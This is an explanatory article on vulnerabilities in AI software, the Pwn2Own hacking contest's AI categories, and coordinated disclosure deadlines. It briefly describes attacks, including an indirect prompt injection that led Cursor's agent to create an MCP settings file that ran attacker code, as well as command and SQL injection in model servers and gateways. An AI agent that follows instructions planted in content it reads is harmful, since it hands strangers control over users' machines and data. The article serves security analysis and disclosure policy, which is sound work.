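# Hacking contests and the disclosure of vulnerabilities in AI software

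## AI software, its flaws and the steps from discovery to attack

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it, passes it questions and returns the answers. That software is ordinary code, much of it open source and only a few years old, and like all code it has security flaws. Vendors, independent researchers and criminals all look for them. Since 2025, part of the search has taken place in public at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that added a category for AI software that year. Its organiser is the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), the bounty programme through which the security company Trend Micro pays researchers for flaws they report. After a report, users sometimes have months to install a fix before anyone attacks them, but in other cases they have no fix at all.

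A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its security rules should forbid. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is a minimal exploit written to show that the flaw is real. The worst vulnerabilities usually allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own commands on a machine over a network. Most public vulnerabilities have a CVE, an identifier such as CVE-2025-23266 that lets people refer to the same flaw.

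### The layers around a model

The software closest to the model is the model server, which loads the model and answers requests to it. Examples include Ollama, which many people run on their own machines, and NVIDIA's Triton. In *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, Ventuzelo and Benazzouz describe a Triton vulnerability that their company, FuzzingLabs, demonstrated at Pwn2Own in 2025. Triton inserted the model's name into an operating system command without checking it, so an attacker could include a second command in the name and run it on the machine with the same rights as the server. NVIDIA released a fix for the vulnerability, CVE-2025-23316, in September 2025.

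Companies that use several models often send their requests through a single gateway, which checks who is calling and forwards each request to the right provider. The gateway therefore holds the keys to all those paid accounts. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, had a vulnerability in the step that checks a caller's key. According to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, the software put the caller's text directly into its database query, which let an attacker read the gateway's database and potentially change it.

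A vector database stores documents, often a company's own, as lists of numbers so that an application can find the passages closest in meaning to a question and add them to the prompt. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer disclosed a vulnerability in Chroma, an open-source vector database, that let attackers run code remotely without logging in (CVE-2026-45829). SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* reported that there was no patch, and ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) reported that the package had nearly 14 million downloads a month.

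The tools that connect software to graphics processors (GPUs) sit at a lower level. Cloud companies run customers' programs in containers, which are packages isolated from the rest of the machine, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives a container access to the GPU. It does this by running small helper programs, called hooks, with full administrator rights on the host machine. CVE-2025-23266 allowed a malicious container to get its own code into one of those hooks and take over the host and every other container on it. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) notes that an attacker needs some access to the container environment before trying this kind of attack. That requirement is a real limit inside a single company but a weak one in a shared cloud, where customers pay to run containers.

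Workflow builders such as Langflow let people join models, data sources and tools into a chain of steps, and they tend to store the logins for whatever they connect. Attackers' aims are easiest to see at this layer, and they need not involve the model. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that intruders who broke into Langflow servers through two vulnerabilities collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners, and tried to move on to other machines.

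The last layer is the coding agent, an AI program that reads and edits code and runs commands on a developer's machine. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor are examples. An attacker who controls one can access whatever the developer can, including source code, passwords and possibly the software the developer ships to others.

### Flaws in the software and misbehaviour of the model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. It may do harm without breaking into anything, and the vendor has no faulty line of code to correct. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for treating jailbreaks separately from software vulnerabilities. If an application passes a stranger's raw queries to a database, the fault lies with the application, because the database is answering queries as designed. A model that responds to a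 hostile prompt is likewise mapping inputs to outputs, as it always does. NVIDIA also questions whether a CVE identifier for one model helps anyone find and repair a flaw, or merely restates an attack that works on all models. It makes an exception when someone deliberately poisons the training data to plant a hidden trigger in a particular model file, because users can identify and replace that file.

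OpenAI's policy (2025) is much the same. It gives no CVE for jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses, but generally gives one for important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software that the company distributes. Both companies sell AI products and have an interest in a narrow definition. However, under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), organisations that assign identifiers may not base their decision on the type of technology alone, so neither company can dismiss a report just because it concerns AI. They must consider whether there is a weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability.

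In coding agents, a model's mistake can combine with a flaw in the surrounding software, as a vulnerability in Cursor shows. An agent reads web pages, messages and other people's files as part of its work, and an attacker can plant text there that the model takes for an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection. Cursor asked for the user's approval before its agent edited certain sensitive settings files, but not before the agent created a new one. According to *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, planted text could therefore lead the agent to create a missing settings file for MCP, a protocol that connects AI programs to outside tools, and that file could make Cursor run the attacker's code.

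The attack therefore required two failures. The model followed a stranger's instructions, which is a general weakness of language models, and the editor had a gap in its permission rules, which is an ordinary bug. Version 1.3.9 closed the gap. Such a fix leaves the model just as easy to trick, but it removes what the attacker stood to gain. Trend Micro saw related causes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor at the 2026 contest. It found that the underlying developer tools had more power than is safe to give an agent, and that the agents asked users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. Trend Micro is withholding the details while the vendors work on fixes, so outsiders can't yet check how close the resemblance is.

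### Why this software is exposed

Many of these services are exposed to the open internet with no login. Trend Micro found this to be common with both Ollama and Chroma, and pointed out that strangers can already use or tamper with many of the Ollama servers without any exploit. A vulnerability can also give them access to the underlying machine. Under the CVE Program's rules, the missing login should itself count as a vulnerability if it is the default setting, but not if an authorised user removed the login through a well-documented change to the defaults.

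Attackers can also use model files, which people download from public collections and tend to think of as data. Some formats can hold instructions. The best known is pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can run code when a program loads the file. Safer formats remove that danger, but the program that reads the file may still have bugs. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz found such a bug in Ollama by feeding it malformed model files. One part of the program accepted oversized fields, and a second part, written in a different language, copied them without checking their size into a space too small to hold them.

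They never got to use it, because Ollama's developers rewrote a large part of the code two weeks before the contest and the bug disappeared without any announcement. Fast release cycles introduce new code before anyone has examined it closely, but they also remove old bugs before a contestant can finish an exploit. A silent fix helps users less than an announced one, because anyone still running an older version gets no notice to upgrade.

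A flaw does more damage in software that runs with high privileges. The Container Toolkit's hooks, for example, need administrator rights. The toolkit is present in about 37% of cloud environments, according to Ventuzelo and Benazzouz.

### Names, scores and lists

The term zero-day has two senses. At a contest, it means a vulnerability that the vendor did not know about. In attack statistics, it means one that attackers exploited before a patch or public notice existed. NVIDIA already knew about the Triton flaw when FuzzingLabs demonstrated it, so the entry was classed as a duplicate. But users had no patch until September, so an attack that summer would have been recorded as a zero-day in the statistics. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch that many users have not installed.

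A severity score, normally on the CVSS scale from 0 to 10, rates how easily an attacker could use a vulnerability and how much damage would follow. Assessors can score the same flaw differently. SecurityWeek reported a score of 8.6 for the Cursor flaw, while cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54135* shows NVD's rating of 9.8. An operator cannot learn from either score, or from the existence of a CVE, whether attacks are happening. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable stressed that a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but does not show whether an organisation should fix it first.

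Catalogues of "known exploited vulnerabilities", or KEV lists, provide evidence of attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* lists three conditions for entry: a CVE, reliable evidence of attacks, and a clear remedy such as an update. An attempt against a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders put online to record attacks, counts as evidence, but scanning or a published proof of concept does not. The LiteLLM flaw (CVE-2026-42208), which had a severity score of 9.3, met the conditions. Attackers used it within days of disclosure, and CISA's entry, reproduced in stack.watch's *SQL Injection via Authorization Header in LiteLLM Proxy (v1.81.16-1.83.6)*, set 11 May 2026 as the date for remedial action.

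The company VulnCheck keeps a larger list. Garrity counts 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in the first half of 2026, 28 of them in AI systems. When he wrote, CISA had listed neither of the two Langflow vulnerabilities, although VulnCheck had seen attackers use both. A piece of AI software's absence from CISA's list is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

### Six events and seventy histories

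Most researchers who report a vulnerability follow some form of coordinated disclosure: they tell the vendor privately first and publish after a patch or an agreed deadline. To judge how well this works one needs some account of what a good outcome is. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, built one from the order in which things happen. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the model in its own documentation. There are six events, which CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines roughly as follows:

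- **V**, vendor aware: the vendor knows of the vulnerability, however it found out.
- **F**, fix ready: the vendor has a working fix in hand, released or not.
- **D**, fix deployed: the fix is in place on the affected system.
- **P**, public aware: the vulnerability is public knowledge.
- **X**, exploit public: anyone can find a method in enough detail to reproduce it. A privately held exploit doesn't count.
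- **A**, attacks observed: there is evidence that someone has used the vulnerability in an attack.

Six events can occur in 720 orders. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* reduces these to 70 with three rules. The first is that the vendor must know about a flaw (V) before a fix can exist (F), and the fix must exist before anyone can install it (D). Only one of the six ways to arrange those three events is allowed, which leaves 120 orders. The second rule assumes that the vendor knows at least as much as the public, so V must either precede public awareness (P) or immediately follow it, which leaves 110. The third is that a public exploit (X) informs the public, so P must either precede X or immediately follow it, which leaves 70. Attacks may occur at any point, including before all the other events.

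Some of the 70 are much better than others. Six events make fifteen pairs, and the first rule sets the order of three. For each of the other twelve, CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* states which event should come first. The vendor's three steps should all come before public knowledge, a public exploit and attacks, which accounts for nine pairs. Public knowledge should come before both a public exploit and attacks, because system owners often have to act before a fix reaches their machines. In the twelfth pair, a public exploit should come before attacks, because CERT/CC reasons that attackers have the greater advantage when they are already using a method that defenders have not seen. CERT/CC is not recommending that people publish exploits.

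The best history, V-F-D-P-X-A, satisfies all twelve preferences, and the worst, A-X-P-V-F-D, satisfies none. The best is almost unattainable for most of the software described above, because people who run their own copy of Ollama or Chroma normally have to hear about a fix before they can install it. A company that hosts its own service can install the fix before telling anyone. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* also calculates how often each preference would be met by luck, if the next event were always a random draw from those still possible. Deployment would come before public knowledge in 3.7% of cases. The vendor would know of the flaw before the first attack in 75%, so meeting that preference alone is little evidence of skill.

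An invented case, with a made-up model server and a hospital that runs it, shows how the scoring works.

| Day | What happens | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher reports a vulnerability privately to the developers | V |
| 40 | The developers finish a patch | F |
| 45 | They release it with a public advisory | P |
| 47 | A stranger compares the old and new code and posts a proof of concept | X |
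| 48 | A honeypot records the first attacks | A |
| 60 | The hospital installs the patch | D |

The order is V-F-P-X-A-D, which satisfies nine of the twelve preferences. The other three all involve D. The researcher and the developers did their part, but the hospital was still open to attack for twelve days. If it had updated on day 46, the order would have satisfied eleven preferences. Another operator of the same server may well have done so, since each installation has its own D and therefore its own history. If the researcher had instead posted an exploit on day 0 without telling the developers, and attacks had begun before they finished a patch, the order would have been X-P-V-A-F-D, which satisfies three preferences.

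The model records the order of events but not the time between them, a limit that CERT/CC acknowledges. If the first attacks had come on day 59 instead of day 48, the hospital would have had two weeks after the advisory to install the patch rather than three days, but the score would still be nine.

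## How a Pwn2Own contest works

Pwn2Own began in April 2007 at CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver, where the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, offered a MacBook to anyone who could break into it. The laptop alone was not enough, so TippingPoint, the company that ran ZDI, added $10,000. The Register's *Safari zero-day exploit nets $10,000 prize* (2007) reported that Dino Dai Zovi found and exploited a flaw in less than twelve hours. ZDI now runs the contest and reports the vulnerabilities to the vendors.

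### From registration to report

At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, Daniel Cohen Hillel and Noam Trobishi attacked the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Under the rules of the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), entrants had to register by 7 May, a week before the start. They filled in a questionnaire and opened a case with ZDI for each target, and ZDI told them which version and configuration they would attack. They could enter only once per target and had to attend in person.

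They also needed a white paper, because a winner must hand one over straight after the attempt. It must state the conditions the attack depends on, the steps for running it and the version it works against. It must also include the faulty code as text, with line numbers and the contestants' own comments, which helps the vendor's engineers find the fault.

On 13 May, ZDI drew the order of attempts at random. Three teams had entered for the toolkit. ZDI's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists Valentina Palmiotti of IBM first and the company Interrupt Labs second. Cohen Hillel and Trobishi drew the last slot, at six in the evening on the second day.

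A team gets three ten-minute tries within half an hour and may use some of that half hour to repair its exploit between tries. The machine runs a fully updated operating system, normally with the target in its default configuration. In Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own returns for 2017 to celebrate 10 years of exploits* (2017), the organisers promised to install the latest patches even if that meant staying up late. Contestants start the exploit with a single command and may not touch it again until they show that it worked. For the toolkit, the attack had to start inside a container that the contestants had prepared and end with their code running on the host machine.

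Cohen Hillel and Trobishi succeeded. The audience sees that an attack works but doesn't learn how. Contestants privately give ZDI the exploit and the white paper, and ZDI passes the details to the vendor. The vendor then has 90 days to release a fix, according to securitypointbreak (2026). An entry is a collision if it works but uses a vulnerability that the vendor or ZDI already knew about, or that another team has already shown. The vendor or ZDI must provide evidence that it already knew. ZDI accepted the toolkit entry as new.

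### What counts as a win

In Berlin, every entry had to achieve arbitrary code execution, meaning that the contestants could make the target machine run any instructions they chose. Crashing a program was not enough. A common harmless demonstration is to make the machine open its calculator, and Childs reported that Satoki Tsuji showed his control of OpenAI's Codex this way. The Zero Day Initiative's rules for the October 2026 contest in Ireland also accept the theft of sensitive information that ZDI specifies in advance.

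The attack must defeat the protections that normally stop hostile code from running. If the target runs in a sandbox, which limits the files and functions a program can reach, the attacker must escape it completely unless the category has a different rule. If a server requires a login, the attack must either work without logging in or bypass the login. A contestant attacking a coding agent may prepare a web page, code repository or media file for the agent to handle during an ordinary task. The contestant's code must then run outside the limits set by the agent's sandbox and permissions.

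Some dangerous attacks and flaws are not eligible for prizes. The Berlin rules excluded jailbreaks that cross no security boundary, attacks that work only when the user has switched off the agent's permission checks, flaws in other companies' extensions, and any use of a function that works as its maker intended. The October rules also excluded prompts that coerce a model into malicious actions, and required that any prompt in a valid entry work regardless of the model. ZDI thus pays for faults in the program around the model, which is much the same standard that NVIDIA and OpenAI use when they assign CVEs.

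The Berlin rules for Megatron Bridge, an NVIDIA tool that converts models between file formats, excluded attacks through pickle files and attacks that need *trust_remote_code*, a setting that allows code supplied with a model to run. Both dangers are well known, so demonstrating them would probably have taught NVIDIA little. Users who open a hostile pickle file are still at risk.

### Prizes and the luck of the draw

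Under the written rules, the first team to break a target takes its prize and the contest for that target ends, unless ZDI chooses to offer more. In practice ZDI does offer more, but Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, warned that later rounds "go down in value". Palmiotti earned $50,000 for breaking the Container Toolkit. (The rules had listed it at $40,000, but the schedule also gave $50,000.) Interrupt Labs then failed to break it, and ZDI counted the next entry, by Cohen Hillel and Trobishi, as the second round and paid them $25,000. Only an earlier success therefore reduces the prize. For Cursor, Childs likewise recorded $30,000 for a team from Viettel Cyber Security and then $15,000 for one from Compass Security.

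The rules give no prize scale for the later rounds, but the payments suggest one. Of the five teams that broke Windows 11 in Berlin, one received the full prize of $30,000, two received half ($15,000 each) and two received a quarter ($7,500 each).

A team prepares its exploit before it knows its place in the draw. If every team is certain to succeed with a different vulnerability, each team's expected prize is the average of the prizes, because it is equally likely to draw any place. For the two Cursor teams, this was ($30,000 + $15,000) / 2, or $22,500. The table applies the inferred scale to a target with a first prize of $40,000, the usual amount for AI targets in Berlin.

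| Teams, all successful | Total paid | Expected per team | Share of first prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 100% |
| 2 | $60,000 | $30,000 | 75% |
| 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 | 67% |
| 4 | $90,000 | $22,500 | 56% |
| 5 | $100,000 | $20,000 | 50% |

Exploits sometimes fail, which lowers a team's own chances but helps it when a rival fails first. If each of the three Container Toolkit teams had an independent two-in-three chance of success, all three would succeed in 8 cases out of 27 and collect $100,000 between them. Two would succeed in 12 cases, for $75,000, and one in 6 cases, for $50,000. In the remaining case, ZDI would pay nothing. The average total is about $74,100, so each team could expect roughly $24,700, just under half the advertised prize, to cover weeks of work and a trip to Berlin.

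Collisions reduce the figure further. Four teams broke Megatron Bridge, which had a first prize of $20,000. The first team won that amount, and the next two won $10,000 each. The fourth, from the Singapore company STAR Labs, used a known vulnerability and got $2,500, apparently half of what a fourth round would have paid. The average was $10,625. ZDI decides the amount for each collision, and it often pays half the prize, but not always. Childs reported that a team whose LiteLLM entry used known vulnerabilities got $8,000, when half of a second-round prize would have been $10,000.

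When two teams find the same vulnerability, the draw alone can decide which of them gets credit. Trend Micro made this point about Claude Code, where two of the four entries collided with vulnerabilities found earlier in the same contest. Popular targets are therefore riskier, because with more rivals a contestant is more likely to be drawn in a later round and to have the same bug as someone else.

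ZDI compensates for a bad draw by awarding the same number of points for a new vulnerability in every round. Cohen Hillel and Trobishi got five points, the same as Palmiotti. The contestant with the most points becomes "Master of Pwn" and receives ZDI reward points worth about $25,000 under the October rules. A team that withdraws after the contest starts loses half the points its entry would have earned.

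### What the results can and cannot measure

A win at Pwn2Own is strong evidence that, on the day of the contest, an outsider could take control of the tested version of the product in the tested configuration. Few other sources of vulnerability reports set such a high standard. Many of the Berlin teams used AI coding agents to look for bugs. All the teams Trend Micro asked said this produced many false alarms, which the ten-minute demonstration on stage filters out.

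The number of wins is a much worse guide to how many flaws a product has, because a team needs only one working attack and has no reason to show a second. The Megatron Bridge teams told Trend Micro that they had found many exploits. ZDI's usual headline figure, the count of zero-days in the contest sense, doesn't rank products by weakness either. Palmiotti needed one bug to defeat the Container Toolkit, while STAR Labs chained five to take over LM Studio, a desktop program for running models. LM Studio added more to the total, but it may well be harder to attack because the attack required five bugs.

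Totals from different contests are just as hard to compare. ZDI counted 47 zero-days in Berlin in May 2026. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reported 98 in Ireland in October, where the targets included phones, printers and smart-home devices.

The contest mostly excludes cloud services. ZDI installs a copy of each target on its own equipment, and the October rules require every vulnerability in an entry to be in that installed version. Contestants can therefore attack the Codex program on a Windows machine but not the OpenAI servers it contacts. They also can't attack any other hosted AI service that customers cannot install.

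A failed attempt is weak evidence that a product is secure. Interrupt Labs could not get its Container Toolkit exploit to work in the time allowed, but Palmiotti's exploit for the same software worked that day. The first team to attack Codex also failed, but the next one won $40,000. An exploit that works one time in ten will probably fail in the contest, but a criminal can often keep trying until someone notices.

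Only one contestant, Park Jae Min, attempted Oracle's Autonomous AI Database in Berlin in May, and the attempt ran out of time. A team from VinSOC tried in October, according to the schedule in Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026). A Russian report by Antipov (2026), *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database*, listed the database among the products broken on the first day. Oracle may have changed the software between the contests, so the October flaw may not have existed in May. Even so, a single attempt that ran out of time was very weak evidence that the database was secure.

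A target that nobody attempts has not been tested at the contest. In Berlin, three of the thirteen AI targets had no entry on the schedule. They were the model runner llama.cpp, the vector database extension pgvector and NVIDIA's Dynamo, which spreads a model's work over many machines. Microsoft's Hyper-V, which had the largest single prize, $250,000, had no entry either. Researchers may have tried these targets and found nothing, or they may have preferred easier ones. The organiser, Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), had also turned some applicants away. The schedule does not show which explanation applies. By October, Dynamo had a challenger. After the 2025 contest in Ireland ended without a working attack on WhatsApp, ZDI brought the target back with the remark "We know the bugs are out there." It gave no evidence for that, and it had reason to sound confident because it was looking for entrants.

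Frequent updates can also keep contestants away. Ollama, LiteLLM and LM Studio each had a first prize of $40,000, but Ollama drew only one entry and the other two drew three each. Trend Micro says this is because a competitor may work on an exploit for weeks and then find that it fails on the latest version, which ZDI installs. The year before, FuzzingLabs had lost its Ollama bug this way when the code was rewritten.

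A lone contestant has no rivals, but if there is an even chance that an update will break the exploit before the attempt, the expected prize is only $20,000. Each Cursor team with a dependable exploit could expect more than that, even though the first prize was smaller. Only one team, from the company Out Of Bounds, attacked Ollama. It used two bugs, one of which someone had already reported but Ollama had not fixed, and received $28,000.

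The small number of entries targeting Ollama therefore reflects how often it releases updates at least as much as the quality of its code. An exploit that fails at the contest because of an update may still work on every server whose owner has not installed that update.

### What vendors and sponsors gain

A vendor whose product is hacked gets some bad publicity, but it also receives a working exploit and a white paper explaining the flaw. Trend Micro pays the prizes, so the vendor can get this information without running its own bounty programme. Under the rules, the exploits and white papers become Trend Micro's property. Trend Micro sells security products, and the contest gives it publicity and early knowledge of serious flaws.

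Some vendors pay to take part. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025) lists Meta, which owns WhatsApp, as a partner, and the storage-device makers Synology and QNAP as co-sponsors. Sponsorship lets a company direct skilled researchers towards products it worries about. Because prize sizes partly reflect who contributed money, they are a poor measure of a target's difficulty or importance. Amazon Web Services co-sponsored the 2026 Berlin contest, which allowed ZDI to raise the prize for Firecracker, Amazon's software for isolating cloud customers from one another, to $100,000, but no team on the schedule attempted it.

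## Disclosure deadlines and the reasons for them

After Pwn2Own, vendors have 90 days to fix the flaws that contestants used. In November 2026, two prolific finders of vulnerabilities announced shorter deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will reduce its deadline to 30 days by January 2028. The AI company Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. Both argue that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it. A short deadline helps users only if the vendor works faster, which the volunteers behind a small open-source project may be unable to do.

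### Three positions

Vendors have usually wanted researchers to keep a flaw private until a fix is ready, however long that takes. Their best argument is that publishing earlier exposes every user to attack with no fix to install. Microsoft was among the companies that pressed researchers to coordinate with developers, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) takes a similar line on flaws that the company's own tools find in other people's software. It commits OpenAI to no timetable and, in most cases, to publishing only with the vendor's consent. But a vendor under no pressure may be slow. Project Zero (2019) reports that its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors set the date, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

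Supporters of full disclosure would publish a flaw at once, arguing that attackers may already have it and that people who know about it can at least disconnect a machine or block access to it. When CERT/CC decided in 2000 to wait 45 days before publishing, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", as Government Technology reported. He also conceded that CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did. Immediate publication makes most sense where owners can protect themselves without a patch. For example, the owner of a publicly reachable vector database can put it behind a firewall the same day.

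The third position is coordinated disclosure with a fixed date for publication. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. A fixed date gives the vendor a reason to hurry and researchers a reason to wait. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC argues that without a responsible route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they must go public themselves to force the vendor to act.

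Project Zero offers some evidence that deadlines work. The team compared reports on the same product over seven years and found that one vendor's responses had become 40% faster. Another vendor doubled the regularity of its security updates. Zero Day Initiative's *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* credits a cut in the deadline from 180 days to 120 with helping to shorten the time vendors take to fix bugs. These are before-and-after comparisons by organisations defending their own rules. Vendors were also improving their update systems for other reasons over the same years, so deadlines probably explain only part of the improvement.

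### What the main policies allow

The table shows the rules in force in early December 2026, along with the changes already announced.

| Organisation | Clock starts | Time allowed | Main exceptions | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDI | Report to the vendor | 120 days; 90 after Pwn2Own; 30, 60 or 90 if an earlier patch was faulty | Rare extensions | An advisory; a limited one with protective steps if the vendor has no fix and no good reason |
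| Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days if attacks have begun; earlier if details are already public or the vendor asks; rare extensions | A brief notice within about a week, then the technical details |
| CERT/CC | Report to CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner for attacks or very serious threats; later if a standard must change | A public note, with any statement from the vendor |
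| Anthropic | Report to the vendor or maintainer | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest | 7 days if attacks have begun; 14 more days if a fix is close; longer for hard cases | Details at the deadline; after a patch, full details follow 30 days later (45 under the old rule) |
| OpenAI | No clock | No fixed time | Publication without consent if, for example, attacks have begun, the vendor does not respond or the law requires it | Decided case by case |

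ZDI's 120 days are now the longest fixed allowance in the table. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows the organisation to send protective filters to Trend Micro's customers when it notifies the vendor. Those customers can have some protection during the four months, while everyone else waits for the patch. ZDI sets shorter limits for faulty patches because attackers can already see from the first patch where to look.

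Project Zero has also changed how long it waits after a patch before publishing details. Until November, if the vendor met the deadline, it published 30 days after the patch to give users time to install it. *90+30 policy*, from Project Zero, gives two examples. If a vendor patched on day 47, the details came out on day 77, and if it patched on day 83, they came out on day 113. Under the new rule, described in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), the details come out on day 90 in both cases, which gives users of the first product 43 days to install the patch and users of the second seven. Unlike before, vendors can give their users more time by patching sooner. If neither vendor is faster by 2028, when the limit is 30 days, the details will come out 17 days before the first patch and 53 days before the second.

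Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published an early notice of each report, which names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the notices were mainly for companies that build on somebody else's code. Such a company may ship a fix to its own customers long after the original developers have written it, partly because nobody told it to expect one. Project Zero called this a trial, but was still adding entries to its *Reporting Transparency* page on 3 November 2026.

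Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, arguing that everyone knows complex software has flaws. That argument is persuasive for Apple's image-handling code, which is on the list. It would be less persuasive for a small model server, because naming the product leaves much less code to search. An attacker might well be willing to run an AI tool on that code for a day.

Anthropic has not held firmly to its 90-day deadline. Nearly three weeks after it opened a public dashboard of its findings, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed the deadline without being published and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some overdue high- and critical-severity reports were still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Maintainers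 who have seen one deadline pass without consequence have less reason to believe that Anthropic will enforce the next, shorter one.

### An economic model of the deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled the choice of a deadline as two decisions. A planner acting for society, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Patching quickly costs the vendor more because it has to take engineers off other work, but a delay costs users more because attackers may find the flaw first. The vendor bears only part of the users' losses, through lost sales or damage to its reputation, so it usually waits longer than is best for society.

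A simplified version needs five quantities:

- **t** is the day on which the vendor releases the patch.
- **T** is the deadline, when the details become public.
- **C(t)** is the vendor's cost of having a patch ready by day t, which falls as t rises.
- **L(t, T)** is the users' expected loss up to day t, which grows faster after day T if there is still no patch.
- **λ** is the share of that loss which the vendor bears, between 0 and 1.

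The vendor chooses t to minimize C(t) + λL(t, T). The cost to society is C(t) + L(t, T), which includes the users' full loss.

Suppose that producing a patch in t days costs C(t) = $3,600,000/t, or $60,000 for 60 days and $30,000 for 120 days. Users lose an average of $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $5,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses, and all users install the patch as soon as it appears. These invented figures give the following results.

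| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 54 | $66,667 | $150,000 | $216,667 |

With a 60-day deadline, the vendor finishes the patch on day 60. Waiting one more day would save it about $1,000 in engineering costs but add $1,250 to its share of the users' losses. With a 30-day deadline, waiting a day longer would save it nearly $4,000, so it accepts the penalty and finishes on day 54. Users then face 24 days of attacks on a public flaw, and society is worse off than it would be with no deadline.

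Project Zero's records are weak evidence that real vendors aim for the deadline in this way. Of 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days. They fixed 238 of the remaining 298, or four in five, during the next two weeks, the longest grace period the team normally offered. Project Zero gave the extra time only to vendors that promised a fix within it, so the figure probably reflects planning around the limit more than a late burst of effort.

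The example also helps in judging the move to 30 days. Suppose that AI makes it much easier for attackers to find the flaw on their own, so that users lose $4,000 a day even while it is secret. A vendor with no deadline would now patch on day 60, at a total cost of $300,000. With a 30-day deadline it would still patch on day 54, at a total cost of $306,667. The short deadline still does slightly more harm than good, but it now adds only $6,667 to the total instead of $66,667, because secrecy no longer protects users very well.

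If AI instead cuts the cost of making a patch to a quarter, and the other figures keep their original values, the vendor meets the 30-day deadline and the total falls to $60,000, against $75,000 with no deadline. Rediscovery therefore makes a missed deadline less harmful, but a 30-day limit helps only if vendors repair flaws faster. Silvanovich's timetable fits this reasoning. The vendors that Project Zero consulted warned that with an immediate cut, flaws would become public while vendors were still improving their processes, and the team is lowering the limit in stages.

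Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch. When some users can protect themselves by other means, the planner has more leverage and should set a shorter deadline. But those measures can raise the total cost to society, because users who take them can leave others worse off.

### Volunteers, weekly releases and public fixes

The model assumes a vendor that loses money when its users are harmed, but many open-source maintainers have no customers to lose. A deadline puts the least pressure on developers with little to lose, who are also the most likely to miss it. If λ in the example were 1% instead of 25%, a 60-day deadline would bring the patch forward from day 600 to about day 268, but the flaw would be public for more than 200 days before it was patched. Users' losses would rise from $600,000 to about $1.1 million.

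Maintainers usually care about their users and may lack time more than motivation. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes already stretched maintainers having to sort real flaws from plausible mistakes in a flood of AI-generated reports. The security company had just spent a week using OpenAI's models to look for bugs in open-source projects. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of these vulnerabilities, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about 12%. The figures suggest that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them, but they do not give a repair rate for AI tools, because some of the reports were only days old and the projects cover open-source software in general.

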